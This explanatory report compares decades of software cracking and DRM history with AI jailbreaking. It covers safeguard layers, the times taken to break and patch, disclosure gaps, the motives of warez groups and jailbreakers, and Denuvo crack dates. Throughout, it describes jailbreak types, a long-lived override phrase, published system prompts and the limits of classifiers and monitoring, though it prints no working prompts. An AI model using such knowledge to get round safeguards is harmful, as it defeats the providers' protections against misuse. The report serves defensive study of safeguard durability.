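# What software cracking communities predict about how long AI model safeguards will last

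## What a crack, an exploit and a jailbreak have in common

Software cracking is the removal of the technical protections that stop people from copying or using a program without permission. Hobbyists have done it since the early days of home computers, so there are decades of records on how soon protections fail and how fast cracks spread. AI jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is much newer. The companies that run these models have only a few years of evidence for predicting how long a safeguard will last. Records of cracked games and exploited software can help them only to the extent that those cases resemble jailbreaking.

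### The terms

Digital rights management, or DRM, is technology that stops people from copying or using software or media without permission. A video game that checks for a valid licence each time it starts has DRM, and so does an e-book that opens only in the buyer's account. A crack is a modified program or added file that makes protected software run without its protection, so that the game, for example, starts for anyone who has a copy. Many cracks come from the warez scene, a closed network of groups that race to crack software and media and release them for free.

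An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software, usually to get into someone else's system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a familiar case, in which an attacker uses a text field on a badly built website to read or change the whole database behind it. A patch is the maker's repair. In this case, the patch is a safer way of building the database query, so that the database cannot treat typed text as a command. On a phone, patches arrive in the updates that install overnight. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day as long as the maker does not know of it or has not fixed it.

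A jailbreak needs no code. A user phrases a request in an unusual way, and the chatbot answers something it would normally decline. Jailbreaks differ in reach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company released that June, separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock requests the company blocks only out of caution, from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

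A crack, an exploit and a jailbreak can each take great skill and weeks of work to develop, but the result is a file or a piece of text that other people can copy with almost no effort. They work in different ways. A crack alters the program, while an exploit takes advantage of a mistake already in it. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so the model still refuses the next user who makes the same request without the jailbreak.

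### The layers around a model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the refusals are copied along with the model. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. OpenAI's image generator uses classifiers to screen each request before making a picture, then checks the picture before the user sees it.

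Slower layers back these up. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, describes offline monitoring, in which stronger classifiers check conversations afterwards. These can catch more than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. The company also hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for each universal jailbreak they report. Developers can sanction users too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* provides for disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones.

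*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides the layers more finely, listing six stages at which a defence can act, from training to a guard on the finished answer. A test may cover only one of these stages. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the bare model and warns that they measure a single layer, since the product adds classifiers.

A provider can close an account in moments, and classifiers are the next fastest layer to change. In a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to produce a new classifier and another one to two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could add days. The company puts an ordinary repair at 1 to 10 days from start to finish, and a repair for an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness at weeks to months. Some classifiers may be even quicker to change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard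 applies a written policy, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* recommends it for harms that change quickly.

Users can sometimes see this layer change. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" tripped Fable 5's filters the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article was published. Quick changes are not always improvements, however. In Anthropic's trial, the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that tuning a system like Fable 5's biology filter takes time and repeated attempts, so an estimate of hours is best treated as a minimum.

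Refusal training is the slow layer, because changing it means a new training run. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a study of defences for small models, notes that training-level methods need costly human labelling or retraining and may still fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) adds that developers must keep updating these methods as attacks change. The gains can be large. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but that improvement came with a new model. Astra is also a partial exception, because OpenAI trained it with an adjustable boundary that lets the company make refusals stricter for accounts it flags as high-risk without retraining.

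### Who holds the thing under attack

The comparison depends on where the protection runs. A game's copy protection generally runs on the buyer's computer. Someone trying to break it can halt the program, inspect it and start over as often as they like, without the publisher seeing any of this. Once a crack exists, the publisher can protect the next game better but cannot recall the copies already distributed.

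Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are in much the same position. Anyone who has the files can run the model without a classifier and remove its trained refusals. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warns of altered copies that nobody controls. Anthropic includes the theft of its own model's parameters among the threats it plans for, because a thief would have a private copy without the company's added safeguards.

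A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. The attacker sends text and gets text back. Failed attempts can leave traces in the provider's logs, and the provider can change a safeguard for every user at once.

Ordinary software falls somewhere in between. Its maker can write a patch, but unlike a fix to a hosted model, the patch then has to reach the user's machine. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how long fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of Android, took to reach Google's Pixel phones. In its small sample of eight pairings of a flaw and a device where a patch did arrive, all eight patches took more than 60 days and four took more than 180.

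Crack dates should be a better guide to open-weight models than to hosted ones, and the history of exploits and patches is probably a closer match for hosted models. This rule is rough because some games keep part of their code on the publisher's server, and some AI companies let partners run their models in environments with different safeguards.

### Four times, one timeline

"How long did the safeguard last?" has at least four answers. Time to first break runs from the release of a safeguard to the first working way past it. Spread lag runs from that break to the point at which many people can use it. The time until the provider notices also starts at the first break. Time to patch runs from the moment the provider notices until a repair takes effect. The days in this example are invented:

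| Day | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A provider releases a new safeguard | The clock starts |
| 6 | Someone finds the first working way past it | Time to first break: 6 days |
| 9 | The method is on public forums and many people can use it | Spread lag: 3 days |
| 11 | The provider notices | Time until the provider notices: 5 days |
| 14 | The repair takes effect | Time to patch: 3 days |

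The exposure window, the time during which a break works and has no patch, is the sum of the last two, or eight days. The public had the method for five of those days. If the provider had noticed and repaired the flaw within three days of the first break, hardly anyone would have used it, so noticing a flaw a day sooner helps as much as patching it a day faster. For a cracked game, the event in the last row never happens, at least for the copies already sold.

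Anthropic has put its own target in similar terms. In May 2025, it forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each one stayed open for two days, a new one could appear no more than once every ten to twenty days. Meeting that target depends as much on noticing jailbreaks quickly as on fixing them quickly.

AI companies may have more trouble noticing jailbreaks than fixing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no reporting channel. Automatic detection helps, but in *JailbreaksOverTime*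 (2025), a detector trained on one month of data got worse over the following nine months.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of what AI models can do in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes software flaws on to vendors. The median time from report to published fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, much longer than the 1 to 10 days reported for a jailbreak. Part of the gap comes from the programme's 120-day deadline, since people tend to work to a deadline. The Chrome browser's team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. The jailbreak figure is also less reliable, because it is a company's account of what it can often do, while the software figures come from dated records.

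Dated records can also mislead, because the same figure can measure different things. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites two earlier studies that both report 11 days, but one figure is the median time between patch releases and the other is the average time to fix a reported flaw. The date when exploitation began can also be uncertain. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 59 flaws for which the evidence of a patch came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. For 50 of them, the "exploitation" date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun earlier. Jailbreaks are hard to date for the same reason, since the first public post may not be the first break.

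### The comparison with computer security

Several groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, have already looked to computer security for lessons. Their *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the AI Security Institute, examines how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies suggest that bug bounties for jailbreaks could work much as disclosure programmes do for ordinary software.

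*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes safety fine-tuning, the late stage of training that instils refusals, as an arms race in which developers mostly react. When an attacker finds a method, the developer patches it, but many similar ones remain. The paper compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-days, with the balance of effort heavily in the attacker's favour. Bloggers can keep lists of working jailbreaks, while a new defence takes substantial effort and carries over poorly to other attacks. The paper predicts that defenders cannot stay ahead without a large upfront investment that changes this balance.

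Their second argument is that developers add safety after the model has learned nearly everything else, and fine-tuning cannot cover all the inputs to which the model can respond. One precedent is conventional software, where errors in how programs handle memory still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities after decades of defensive research. The lasting solution has been to use programming languages that rule out such errors or to prove the code correct. Image recognition is a less encouraging precedent. Some 9,000 papers have produced no satisfactory long-term defence, though researchers there usually gave the attacker full access to the model. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that attackers will keep winning until developers build "more principled" defences.

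This is a position paper with little measurement. The only long duration it gives is the 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024, during which a single stock phrase worked against OpenAI's models. The start date comes from an online encyclopedia of memes and the end date from a news report on OpenAI's fix. The phrase also worked by overriding the instructions a developer gives a model, which is different from getting past refusal training.

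Some experimental evidence partly supports the claim about patching one attack at a time. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that the best methods cut the success of attacks more than 15-fold after seeing one example of each strategy, but generally reduced the success of variants by less. A patch can therefore block much more than the prompt it was made for, but it does not reliably block the whole family of attacks. Anthropic is more hopeful and expects repairs to add up, because training against one category of jailbreak has sometimes protected against entirely new categories.

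### A prompt is not a program

The main objection to this comparison is that a model has no single lock to remove. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that, unlike ordinary software, a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's logic. Its flaws are therefore often harder to pin down, even when they are easy to exploit, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

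David C argues that prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, may never have a complete fix. The web-form flaw can be fully fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation to enforce. The same seems to hold for jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports a mathematical argument that models behind filters can never be completely safe.

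Williams-King and colleagues start from the same missing boundary between instructions and data. They compare it with memory errors, which programmers have fought for decades without finding a general cure, while the NCSC post contrasts it with a flaw that has one. Both can be right. The objection is a reason not to borrow numbers from the parts of software security where a patch fixes the problem for good, but it applies much less to the parts where patching has never done so.

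Two of the four times are harder to measure for models than for games, because a cracked game either starts or it doesn't, while people can disagree about whether a model has been broken. When the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass of Fable 5 soon after launch, Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Its scores depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. The time to first break will depend on which level counts as a break.

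Measuring time to patch also requires a threshold for what counts as patched. After a report of another bypass that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, which is a very good fix but not a complete one. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, suggested measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes instead, since enough effort will deter a lot of people.

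## Interviews, fieldwork and court files on why people crack and jailbreak

Whether enough effort will deter a lot of people, as Sharma suggests, depends on what those people want. Effort puts off someone who wants a free game or an answer the model refuses to give, but it can attract someone who wants a hard problem to solve. Researchers have studied the warez scene since at least 2001, and they mostly describe people who enjoy the difficulty. There is less research on jailbreakers, and it began in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

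### How a release group works

According to Eve's *warez* (2021), the scene began on bulletin board systems, which were single computers that members dialed into by phone, and moved to private internet servers in the mid-to-late 1990s. Its members work in release groups and mostly know each other by pseudonym. Basamanowicz's *Release Groups & Digital Copyright Piracy* (2011) reconstructs how these groups work from the court files of 93 people convicted in US courts after three federal operations between 2001 and 2005.

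A release goes through five steps. First, a supplier gets a copy of the work, sometimes weeks before it goes on sale. Some suppliers break into company servers, some have jobs that give them early access, and others buy the product. A cracker then removes the protection, and a tester checks that the program still runs, sending it back if it doesn't. A packager names and splits the files according to the scene's rules. Finally, couriers copy the release between private servers. Members call the fastest and best-hidden servers topsites.

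The 93 defendants had these main roles:

| Role | Task | Defendants | Sent to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader or senior member | Makes the group's decisions | 11 | 7 |
| Server operator | Runs the private servers | 19 | 9 |
| Supplier | Obtains the program, film or album | 16 | 4 |
| Cracker | Removes the protection | 5 | 0 |
| Tester or packager | Checks the result and prepares the files | 2 | 2 |
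| Courier | Moves releases between servers | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | | 35 | 5 |

These numbers don't reliably show how many people do each job. An earlier book that Basamanowicz cites suggests that couriers outnumber everyone else in the scene combined, yet only five of the defendants were mainly couriers. Police could also observe some steps more easily than others. In one operation, they set up their own servers and had an informant persuade groups to use them, which exposed the people who supplied and moved files more readily than the people who cracked them.

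The sentencing was also odd, because both testers went to prison and none of the crackers did, even though a group has nothing to release without a cracker. One tester had no special computer skills. He was looking for engineering software to practise on at home, and a group gave him copies in return for checking that they worked.

The US Department of Justice estimated that a release could reach servers around the world within minutes and public file-sharing networks within hours. Most groups would prefer to keep their releases off public networks. *Release Groups & The Scene* (Crisp, 2017) describes them as hostile to public sites such as the Pirate Bay, even though those sites make the groups' names known. A crack could therefore spread very quickly even when its makers wanted to keep it to themselves.

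### How speed becomes status

In the scene, only the first valid release counts. Chandra's *Order in the Warez Scene* (2016) found that groups check a database of earlier releases before they publish, because a group that comes second has made a "dupe" and loses standing, even if it didn't know about the other version. Other members can "nuke" a faulty release, even if it came first, by marking it as a breach of the rules. Server operators may then delete it, and the couriers who carried it lose the credits they earned.

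If a group's release is faulty, a rival can publish a "proper", a working version with a note on what was wrong with the first. In November 2008, for example, the group Alias released a proper of a racing game because the installer in a rival's version didn't work. The best time to publish is on or before the day the product goes on sale. The scene calls this a 0-day release, which is different from a zero-day flaw in computer security.

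Crisp counted 277 sets of written rules on one website, the oldest from 1996, covering releases from audiobooks to console games. All of them require the group's name in the file name, so every copy spreads the group's reputation. Each release also includes a text file with credits, boasts and greetings to rivals the group respects. Charts rank groups by their output and couriers by how much they move. Couriers also earn credits that typically let them download three units for every unit they upload.

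Nobody in this system earns a wage, and researchers disagree about what to call the system. In *Electronic Potlatch* (2001), an ethnographic study, Rehn analysed the scene as a gift economy with competitive giving. The title refers to the potlatch, a ceremony of Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest in which hosts gain honour by giving away wealth. Rehn's later article, *The politics of contraband* (2004), calls the scene's arrangements "honor economies". Crisp reports that, in Rehn's account, the act of releasing something matters more than what a group releases.

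The programmer Eric Raymond described crackers as having a gift culture. *A Comment on "Warez D00dz" Culture* disagrees and calls theirs a culture of scarcity. Eve's view is closer to the second. In a blog post, Eve (2020) describes an exchange in which members compete for prestige, which gets them access to servers. They care very little about the files this gives them and value the access mainly for the esteem it brings. Eve's book compares couriers to high-frequency traders, who also use automated software to beat their rivals by fractions of a second.

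If cracking becomes easy, the gift-economy reading predicts that the scene could flourish, because people would have more to give. On the scarcity-economy reading, a crack that anyone can make would earn its maker no honour, so people would lose their reason to take part.

### Why the contest has lasted

Cracking groups compete with no referee and no prize money, which invites cheating. They can rush out bad work, claim someone else's crack or sell what they are supposed to give away. Chandra looked for an explanation in 18,398 text files from 432 groups that released PC games, along with 2,152 notices that groups wrote to the rest of the scene. The files and notices came from a collection covering 1989 to 2010.

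The explanation draws on Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage forests and fisheries without a government or private owner in charge. Ostrom called these common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people away from and which shrink for others as each person uses them. Chandra argues that the contest itself is one too, because a group that cheats may gain some reputation but makes winning worth less to everyone.

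Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to share, and Chandra examined seven of them. They include clear boundaries, rules that members can change, members who watch each other, penalties that rise in steps and easy ways to settle disputes. The files contain examples of these conditions. In 1996 five leading groups wrote common rules and banned another group for releasing fakes and unfinished versions, and a later file warned that the banned group had changed its name. When the group Razor 1911 began making its releases larger than the rules allowed, three groups argued for more than two months before agreeing on new rules.

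Chandra's findings fit Ostrom's conditions well partly because of the method. Chandra started with Ostrom's framework and sorted the text into categories drawn from it, and no second person checked the sorting. Some of the dates are firmer evidence. On 11 December 2001, police carried out 70 search warrants in six countries, and five days later a group released a cracked game with a message announcing the group's return. Chandra also cites research finding that police operations had no effect on the number of releases.

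*Welcome to the Scene* (2012), a network study by Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois, helps to explain this resilience. According to Chandra, the study traced the contacts between groups and found a dispersed network with a few local clusters and no group at its core. Most groups were short-lived, and those with high reputations had released good work consistently over long periods. If police close one group, the others still compete with each other. Basamanowicz thinks arresting crackers would do more damage, because their skills are hard to replace, but the court files don't include a case that tests this.

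All of this research relies on what members chose to write down. *On the ethics of studying pirate cultures* (Eve, 2020) describes studying documents in which people brag about their crimes under pseudonyms, without contacting those people. Avoiding contact is safer for everyone, but it means researchers can't ask follow-up questions. Chandra also found a norm that groups should boast less and be judged by their work. Members who followed it left fewer traces, so the archives probably make the scene look more boastful than it was.

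Court files have the opposite bias, because their statements about motives come largely from letters to judges and sentencing papers, whose writers wanted the defendant to look harmless. Prosecutors, however, had reason to make the same person look important. Basamanowicz checked the court files against press interviews and the groups' own files, but those sources are prone to boasting.

### The first jailbreakers

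*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included researchers, programmers, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for companies such as Microsoft and Google.

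Most participants attacked models in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. Many also worried about what could happen if nobody tested the models publicly. Some did it for a living, and one said they wanted to get hired. Many mentioned social credit. One participant had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

The attacks were quick by the standards of software cracking. Most non-professional participants estimated that one attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. *Wars Of The Warez*, a thesis on people who crack Denuvo, a commercial protection system for video games, gives an estimate of days or even weeks per crack. Both figures are loose estimates rather than logged hours.

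The jailbreakers posted on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and had nothing like the scene's private servers. One of them guessed that the core of the activity was at most a dozen people on Twitter. They borrowed freely from each other and were careful not to take credit for other people's ideas. Even professional testers went to Twitter to build up their tools.

This picture of friendly curiosity is limited by how Inie and colleagues defined the activity. They named it "LLM red teaming", after the military practice of having a friendly team play the enemy, and made the absence of malice part of the definition. The study therefore excludes people who keep their jailbreaks secret or use them for crime. The researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. They also avoid giving percentages because they aimed to map the range of motives, not measure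 how common each one is.

The interviews also predate Anthropic's classifiers and its five-figure bounties. The estimate of an afternoon per attack therefore describes the models of early 2023, and doesn't show how long a universal jailbreak takes today.

Pliny the Liberator, who posted the disputed bypass of Fable 5, is one of the few widely known jailbreakers. TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails* summarises an interview in which Pliny argued that every major model can be broken and that no company had yet built one Pliny couldn't crack. Pliny publishes both jailbreaks and the hidden instructions that companies give their models, because Pliny thinks users benefit from knowing what is hidden from them. According to the summary, many of the jailbreak techniques keep working for months after publication.

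TWiT labels the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the wording may not be Pliny's. The summary gives no dates for the techniques that lasted for months. Pliny's reputation also depends on models being breakable, much as a release group's depends on its cracks, so these claims need support from dated records.

### Five motives compared

**Play** is the motive that crackers and jailbreakers share most clearly. A cracker from a group connected to Fairlight, one of the best-known release groups, told a US court that the codes were an intellectual challenge. Another defendant described the whole activity as a sort of game. *Wars Of The Warez*, a thesis based on observation of online communities, gives three reasons for cracking Denuvo: competition, creative problem-solving and the scene's aesthetics, meaning the art and imagery that help crackers feel part of a fantasy world. Jailbreakers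 described something similar, and one spoke of a "trance state" of trial and error that could take up an hour or two.

For crackers, the fun seems to grow with the difficulty. Chandra found that every new protection scheme set off a frenzy to be the first to break it, and in interviews cited by Basamanowicz, crackers also named the challenge of defeating DRM as an important motive. Criminologists call it counterproductive prevention when a measure encourages the behaviour it was meant to stop. A stronger safeguard on an AI model could have the same effect on some people. The interviews with jailbreakers can't settle whether it would, because the safeguards at the time were easy to get past, and participants often enjoyed a strange answer even when they failed to get the one they wanted.

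Basamanowicz suggests that publishers could get around the problem by adding protections that are no harder to break but whose effects show up late, so that a group releases a faulty crack and loses face. Jailbreakers already run a similar risk, since a model that complies may still give a wrong answer, but they have less to lose if it does. Inie and colleagues found no shared standards for judging or storing jailbreaks, and nobody has the job of flagging, or "nuking", a bad one.

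Rivalry separates the two groups more sharply. Release groups compete with each other, keep score and trade insults over bad cracks. The jailbreakers in the interviews mostly saw the model or its maker as the opponent, and their most common metaphor for the model was a fortress. Among themselves they behaved more like a team. One compared exchanging ideas to improvised theatre, with people working the same joke over and over. Eve's *Warez* finds a culture of one-upmanship in the scene, where other writers on piracy see communal sharing. Communal sharing is a better description of the jailbreakers of early 2023 than of the release groups.

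**Ideology** appears in both groups, but it pushes only the jailbreakers towards publishing their work. Scene groups say people should be able to try a full program before they buy it, and their files routinely tell users to pay for games they like. One group insisted that it bought all its own games. Some members also hold that software should be free. These beliefs don't commit them to helping the public, and they generally prefer to keep releases inside the scene. Among the jailbreakers, one participant wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control, which a private demonstration would not have done. Pliny's case for transparency also requires publishing.

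A provider may hear quickly about a jailbreak published for ideological reasons, because the person who found it wants people to know, but publishing it also gives everyone else the method. Only one of the 28 participants reported any criticism for publishing, a complaint that the posts were making jailbreaks fashionable.

**Money** is officially taboo in the scene. The group RiTUEL wrote that it worked for fun and opposed any profit from piracy, and Chandra found the same norm across the files, even though other people make a lot of money from cracked software. But according to court files, two film critics sold advance copies of films to warez groups, and one of them sold an estimated 117 titles. The taboo seems to have applied more to selling releases than to buying the material for them.

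Jailbreakers have no such taboo. Some do it as a job, and Anthropic's bounty openly pays outsiders. Interviews with people who post in public cannot show how many others sell jailbreaks to criminals. Anthropic monitors black markets, but this suggests only that the company thinks such a trade is possible.

**Access to forbidden content** matters least to the people who do the most difficult work. Eve describes members who care little about the files they collect, which fits the crackers better than it fits the tester who wanted engineering software. Jailbreakers also tended to have little use for the content and wanted to see whether a model would produce it. Participants described games in which they tried to get a model to explain tax evasion, suggest cannibalism or say how to raise the dead.

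The person who misuses a jailbreak may therefore not be the person who found it. Once the prompt is public, misusing it takes no skill, so the spread lag matters as much as the time to first break. A study of motives is also of limited use to a provider, which could learn that most jailbreakers are curious and harmless and still know little about the people who copy them.

### Whether jailbreaking has a first-release prize

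When a group cracks a game, the result is clear because the program runs and the database shows who was first. The ban on duplicate releases then gives the other groups a reason to move on. A list of crack dates therefore shows when the first group succeeded but not how close the others were, and it may make a protection look as if it faced only one serious attacker.

Jailbreaking has no such register and no agreement on what counts as a break, as the argument over Pliny's Fable 5 examples showed. Attention partly makes up for the missing prize. Inie and colleagues report that each time a major technology company released a new language model, public accounts of its failures appeared within hours. Those early posts closely resemble 0-day releases, but a later post can still win attention by being funnier, clearer or more useful.

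A second jailbreak doesn't count as a duplicate, so people have no reason to stop after the first. They can rework it, try it on other models or collect examples for a blog. Pliny also said, according to TWiT, that old techniques often work on new models with small changes. The cracking scene might not count those changes as new work. Because the scene tends to accept only one crack per game, its output is a poor guide to how many working jailbreaks a provider will face.

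Prize contests restore some of the cracking scene's structure. Inie and colleagues discuss HackAPrompt, a global competition that had ten levels with different restrictions, where the goal was almost always to make the model produce one set phrase. A fixed goal settles what counts as a successful jailbreak, but the researchers wonder whether it also influenced the methods people used. Jailbreak times from such a contest may reflect the puzzle more than how people behave when they choose their own targets.

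A bounty is another partial substitute. Like the scene, it rewards valid results and has someone check them. But the company that made the safeguard judges the result and pays cash for it, and the finder reports to the company instead of the public. A bounty should appeal most to people who want money or professional credit. It offers less to someone like Pliny, who believes in publishing, or someone who enjoys the response to a viral post. The 2022 and 2023 interviews came too early to show how many people a large bounty would win over.

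We might expect jailbreaking to bring less status than cracking because it requires less skill. After the raids of 2004, Fairlight wrote that very few people could penetrate current protections and that those who could deserved respect. It added that people keep their skills but can lose access to a server in an instant. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a jailbreak, and one of the participants challenged friends and family to try. An experiment with 92 people, which Inie and colleagues cite, found that users with no special training could jailbreak models effectively, though people who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to do better.

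Status still mattered among jailbreakers, at least at first. They earned it through wit, spotting strange model behaviour and collecting other people's finds in one place. A few very active users became so well known that AI developers relied on their collections. Crackers with status in the scene get access to a better server, while a well-known jailbreaker might get a job offer. That gives jailbreakers a reason to use a stable name and publish regularly, which helps anyone trying to track them.

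### What happened when the work became easy

Hobbyists who decompile old video games are a recent example of what can happen to a community when its hardest task stops being hard. They rebuild a game's source code from the finished program so that they can run the game on new machines, modify it, find glitches or preserve it. Like cracking, decompilation starts with taking a finished program apart, but its aim is to recover the code rather than to get around a licence check.

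The website decomp.dev tracked how much of each game volunteers had finished in these projects. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it was shutting down. As Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. Encounter said recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far faster, and that they could no longer tell which projects people were leading and which ones AI was doing.

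Encounter objected to the effect of AI-assisted work on the people involved, but had no complaint about the quality of the best of it and accepted that, with guidance and review, it could speed up a project considerably. Outsiders took code that volunteers had written over years, had an AI finish it and released the result as their own project. Others rushed out barely working versions while the original team was still busy. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports the complaint about "bad actors" who abuse openly shared code. Encounter now called the progress counter a "hollow numbers game", though it had once kept volunteers motivated because each fraction of a percent took real effort.

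The site decomp.dev switched off its public list and stopped taking new entries but kept tracking existing projects on their own pages, according to *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026). *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some other decompilation communities have given up altogether.

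The scarcity reading of the warez scene would predict this. Status depended on doing something few people could do, and it collapsed once anyone with an AI subscription could produce a rough version. The scene had already experienced a milder form of automation. Chandra notes that scripts slowly replaced courier groups, and Eve describes automatic trading as frowned upon but apparently widespread. The scene continued, probably because the scripts only moved files and people still did the cracking.

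Encounter is one administrator describing one hobby, and decompilation may be unusually easy to automate. In the "matching" form that Encounter describes, the rebuilt code has to reproduce the original program exactly, so a computer can check every attempt. Jailbreaking has no test as exact. Still, Inie and colleagues list several automated tools for attacking language models, some of which produce jailbreaks that work on many models. They left these tools out of their study because they wanted to understand the people involved.

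At decomp.dev, the community broke down while the number of finished projects kept growing. If jailbreaking goes the same way, a decline in hobbyist activity would be weak evidence that safeguards are holding. The decline could even make providers slower to notice a break, because hobbyists who want credit post their finds where a company can read them, while someone running an automated tool for private use has no reason to.

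## Crack dates and sales data on how long copy protection lasts

Release groups want credit for their work, so they sign and date it. This has left a public record of when each game's protection failed, which jailbreaking mostly lacks. The record is fullest for Denuvo, an Austrian company's system that publishers have used on many of their biggest PC games since 2014.

Before Denuvo, pirates expected to get a PC game on the day it came out, according to TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Piracy Crisis as Resident Evil 7 Gets Cracked in Record Time* (2017). A few older systems had lasted longer. The group Reloaded's crack of Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory, which used StarForce, came out 424 days after the game did. Denuvo gives each copy of a game a token that depends on the buyer's hardware and builds its checks into the game's own code. For most of Denuvo's history, crackers had to work through each game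 separately.

### From months to hours and back

The Chinese group 3DM was the first to break Denuvo, in December 2014, after about a month of work. An upgraded version was so hard to crack that in January 2016 3DM's founder, Bird Sister, nearly gave up on the game Just Cause 3 and warned that there might soon be no free games left. The group announced that it would stop cracking games for a year to see whether sales changed.

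Seven months after that warning, the group CPY cracked Rise of the Tomb Raider, and within days it also cracked Inside. Kotaku's *The PC's Best Piracy Control Is Wavering* (2016) reports that Tomb Raider had gone uncracked for 193 days and Inside for six weeks. TorrentFreak gives "some five months" for Tomb Raider, but 193 days is more than six months, so even the best-known dates need checking.

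By January 2017, CPY needed only five days to crack Resident Evil 7. Copies reached public sites within minutes of the group putting its crack on a topsite, so nearly all of the delay was time to first break rather than spread lag. Kotaku Australia reported later that year that Tekken 7 had lasted four days. By October, crackers were breaking large releases on the day they went on sale, according to TechSpot's *Denuvo protected games now being cracked only hours after release*.

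These are some of the dated cases. A bypass, unlike a full crack, leaves the protection in place and deceives it.

| Game | Year of release | Time from release to public break | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the Tomb Raider | 2016 | 193 days | Crack |
| Inside | 2016 | About 6 weeks | Crack |
| Resident Evil 7 | 2017 | 5 days | Crack |
| Tekken 7 | 2017 | 4 days | Crack |
| Middle-earth: Shadow of War | 2017 | Same day | Crack |
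| Assassin's Creed Origins | 2017 | About 3 months | Crack |
| Hitman 2 | 2018 | 3 days before release | Crack |
| Hogwarts Legacy | 2023 | 12 days | Crack |
| Mafia: The Old Country | 2025 | Almost a year | Crack |
| Resident Evil Requiem | 2026 | About an hour | Bypass |
| Pragmata | 2026 | 2 days before release | Bypass |
| Pragmata | 2026 | About a month | Crack |
| Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | 2026 | Same day | Crack |

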